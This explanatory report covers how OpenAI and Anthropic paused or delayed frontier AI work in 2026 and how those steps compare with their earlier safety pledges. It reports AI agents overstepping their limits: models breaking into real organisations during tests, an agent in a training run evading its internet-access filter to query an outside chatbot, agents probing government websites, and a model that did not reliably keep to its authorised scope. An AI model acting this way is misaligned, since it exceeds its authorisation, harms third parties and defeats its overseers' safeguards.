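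On 7 August, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had also paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company began to release Astra on 3 September.

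These pauses came after an incident, but an earlier promise may also have contributed, because OpenAI's safety framework set conditions for halting development. The pauses delayed OpenAI's work by weeks, but it did not lose the product.

Anthropic also had accidents. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to the Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. It had already withdrawn its strictest promise to pause, in February, so the accidents explain these measures better than any promise does.

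OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the behaviour of OpenAI's agents led to the pause. Altman had agreed with Amodei about slowing down eight days before the 20 September incident, but he had not promised to pause anything.

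The costliest step came a week later, when OpenAI gave up, at least for a time, a product it was about to sell. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Rivals did not act together in any of these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in August, but each was dealing with its own accidents. Competitors did not hold back in the autumn either, while GPT-6.1 Astra was off the market. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

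These steps show that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down alone, which many of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought too much to expect. They are weaker evidence that it will sacrifice its own interests for the common good, because a company whose agents break into other people's systems has its own reasons to stop. It may face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke new laws. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

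### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, describing steps Anthropic had taken alone. The most expensive was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

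He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay differs from the summer's pauses and is closer to the kind of restraint he had called for in September. He had then left it to companies to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, so Anthropic did somewhat more on its own than it had promised. Outside pressure may still have played a part. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that AI companies were under pressure over safety and that Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January.

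Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. But small-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will not lose the full six weeks.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. According to the article, Anthropic had begun requiring that its most sensitive models train and run only on computers with tightly restricted access. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. The hold had had little effect by early December, because Anthropic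 had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

Anthropic was also trying out a 14-day waiting period, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it does not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep humans involved in recursive self-improvement and give them time to study each new model before using it to develop more capable ones.

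The wait would matter more as AI research became faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need 120 days to produce each new generation and can start only when the previous model is available to help. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days, or by 12%. If AI later cuts the research to 10 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 24 days, and a 75-day wait lengthens it to 85. In practice, researchers could keep working with an older model during the wait, so the delay would be smaller. At today's pace, 14 days is a modest sacrifice, but a legal minimum of 60 days or more could become a severe limit on every company.

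The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation. The others are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that get stricter as a model's capabilities increase. Under his plan, a public authority could stop a company from training or releasing a model that didn't meet those standards.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had thought a lot about how to align AI but not at all about how to align the officials who would control it. He also argued that such rules would favour large companies, which can afford many lawyers. Thezvi, by contrast, thinks Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, took part. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects only to pausing alone or to pausing at all, which would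 help readers judge Anthropic's offer in June to pause if its rivals did.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic has given up. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange between Amodei and the critic Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed choices that he said had lost the company money or part of its lead, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the withdrawn promise to pause. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up a good deal of revenue for safety and still develop AI about as fast as it can.

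### What the companies had adopted by early December

| Statement | Condition | Cost | Adopted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: slow down or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | Progress and revenue | No, condition not met |
| Anthropic, September: embedded evaluators | None | Scrutiny, less secrecy | Largely, through METR |
| OpenAI, September: embedded evaluators | None | Scrutiny, less secrecy | Partly, through four narrower pilots |
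| Amodei, September: common limits on the pace of progress | Developers coordinate, with government help where necessary | Slower progress | No |
| OpenAI, September: pause work with tools on its most capable models | None, but OpenAI decides when to resume | Delayed training | Yes, in September |
| Six companies, September: the Accord | None | Staff, audits, scrutiny | First deadlines not yet due |
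| Anthropic, November: postpone pretraining | None, but Anthropic decides when to start | At least six weeks | Under way |
| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait | None | Slower research | On trial |

So far, only the two promises about evaluators allow a fair test of whether a company's unconditional statement predicted what it later did. Anthropic largely kept its promise, and OpenAI partly kept its own. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's two November measures show that the companies will make some sacrifices, but they announced these steps as they took them, so there was no earlier promise to compare them with.

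Even with the August pauses and the shelved release, there are only about a dozen cases, which isn't enough to estimate how often AI companies keep their word. If companies had kept 8 of 12 independent pledges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. These cases are far from independent. The Hugging Face attack led to OpenAI's August pauses and was one of Amodei's two stated reasons for his September essay, which in turn prompted Altman's pledge. Most of the cases also involve just two companies, and a rate of kept promises would leave out developers that made none.
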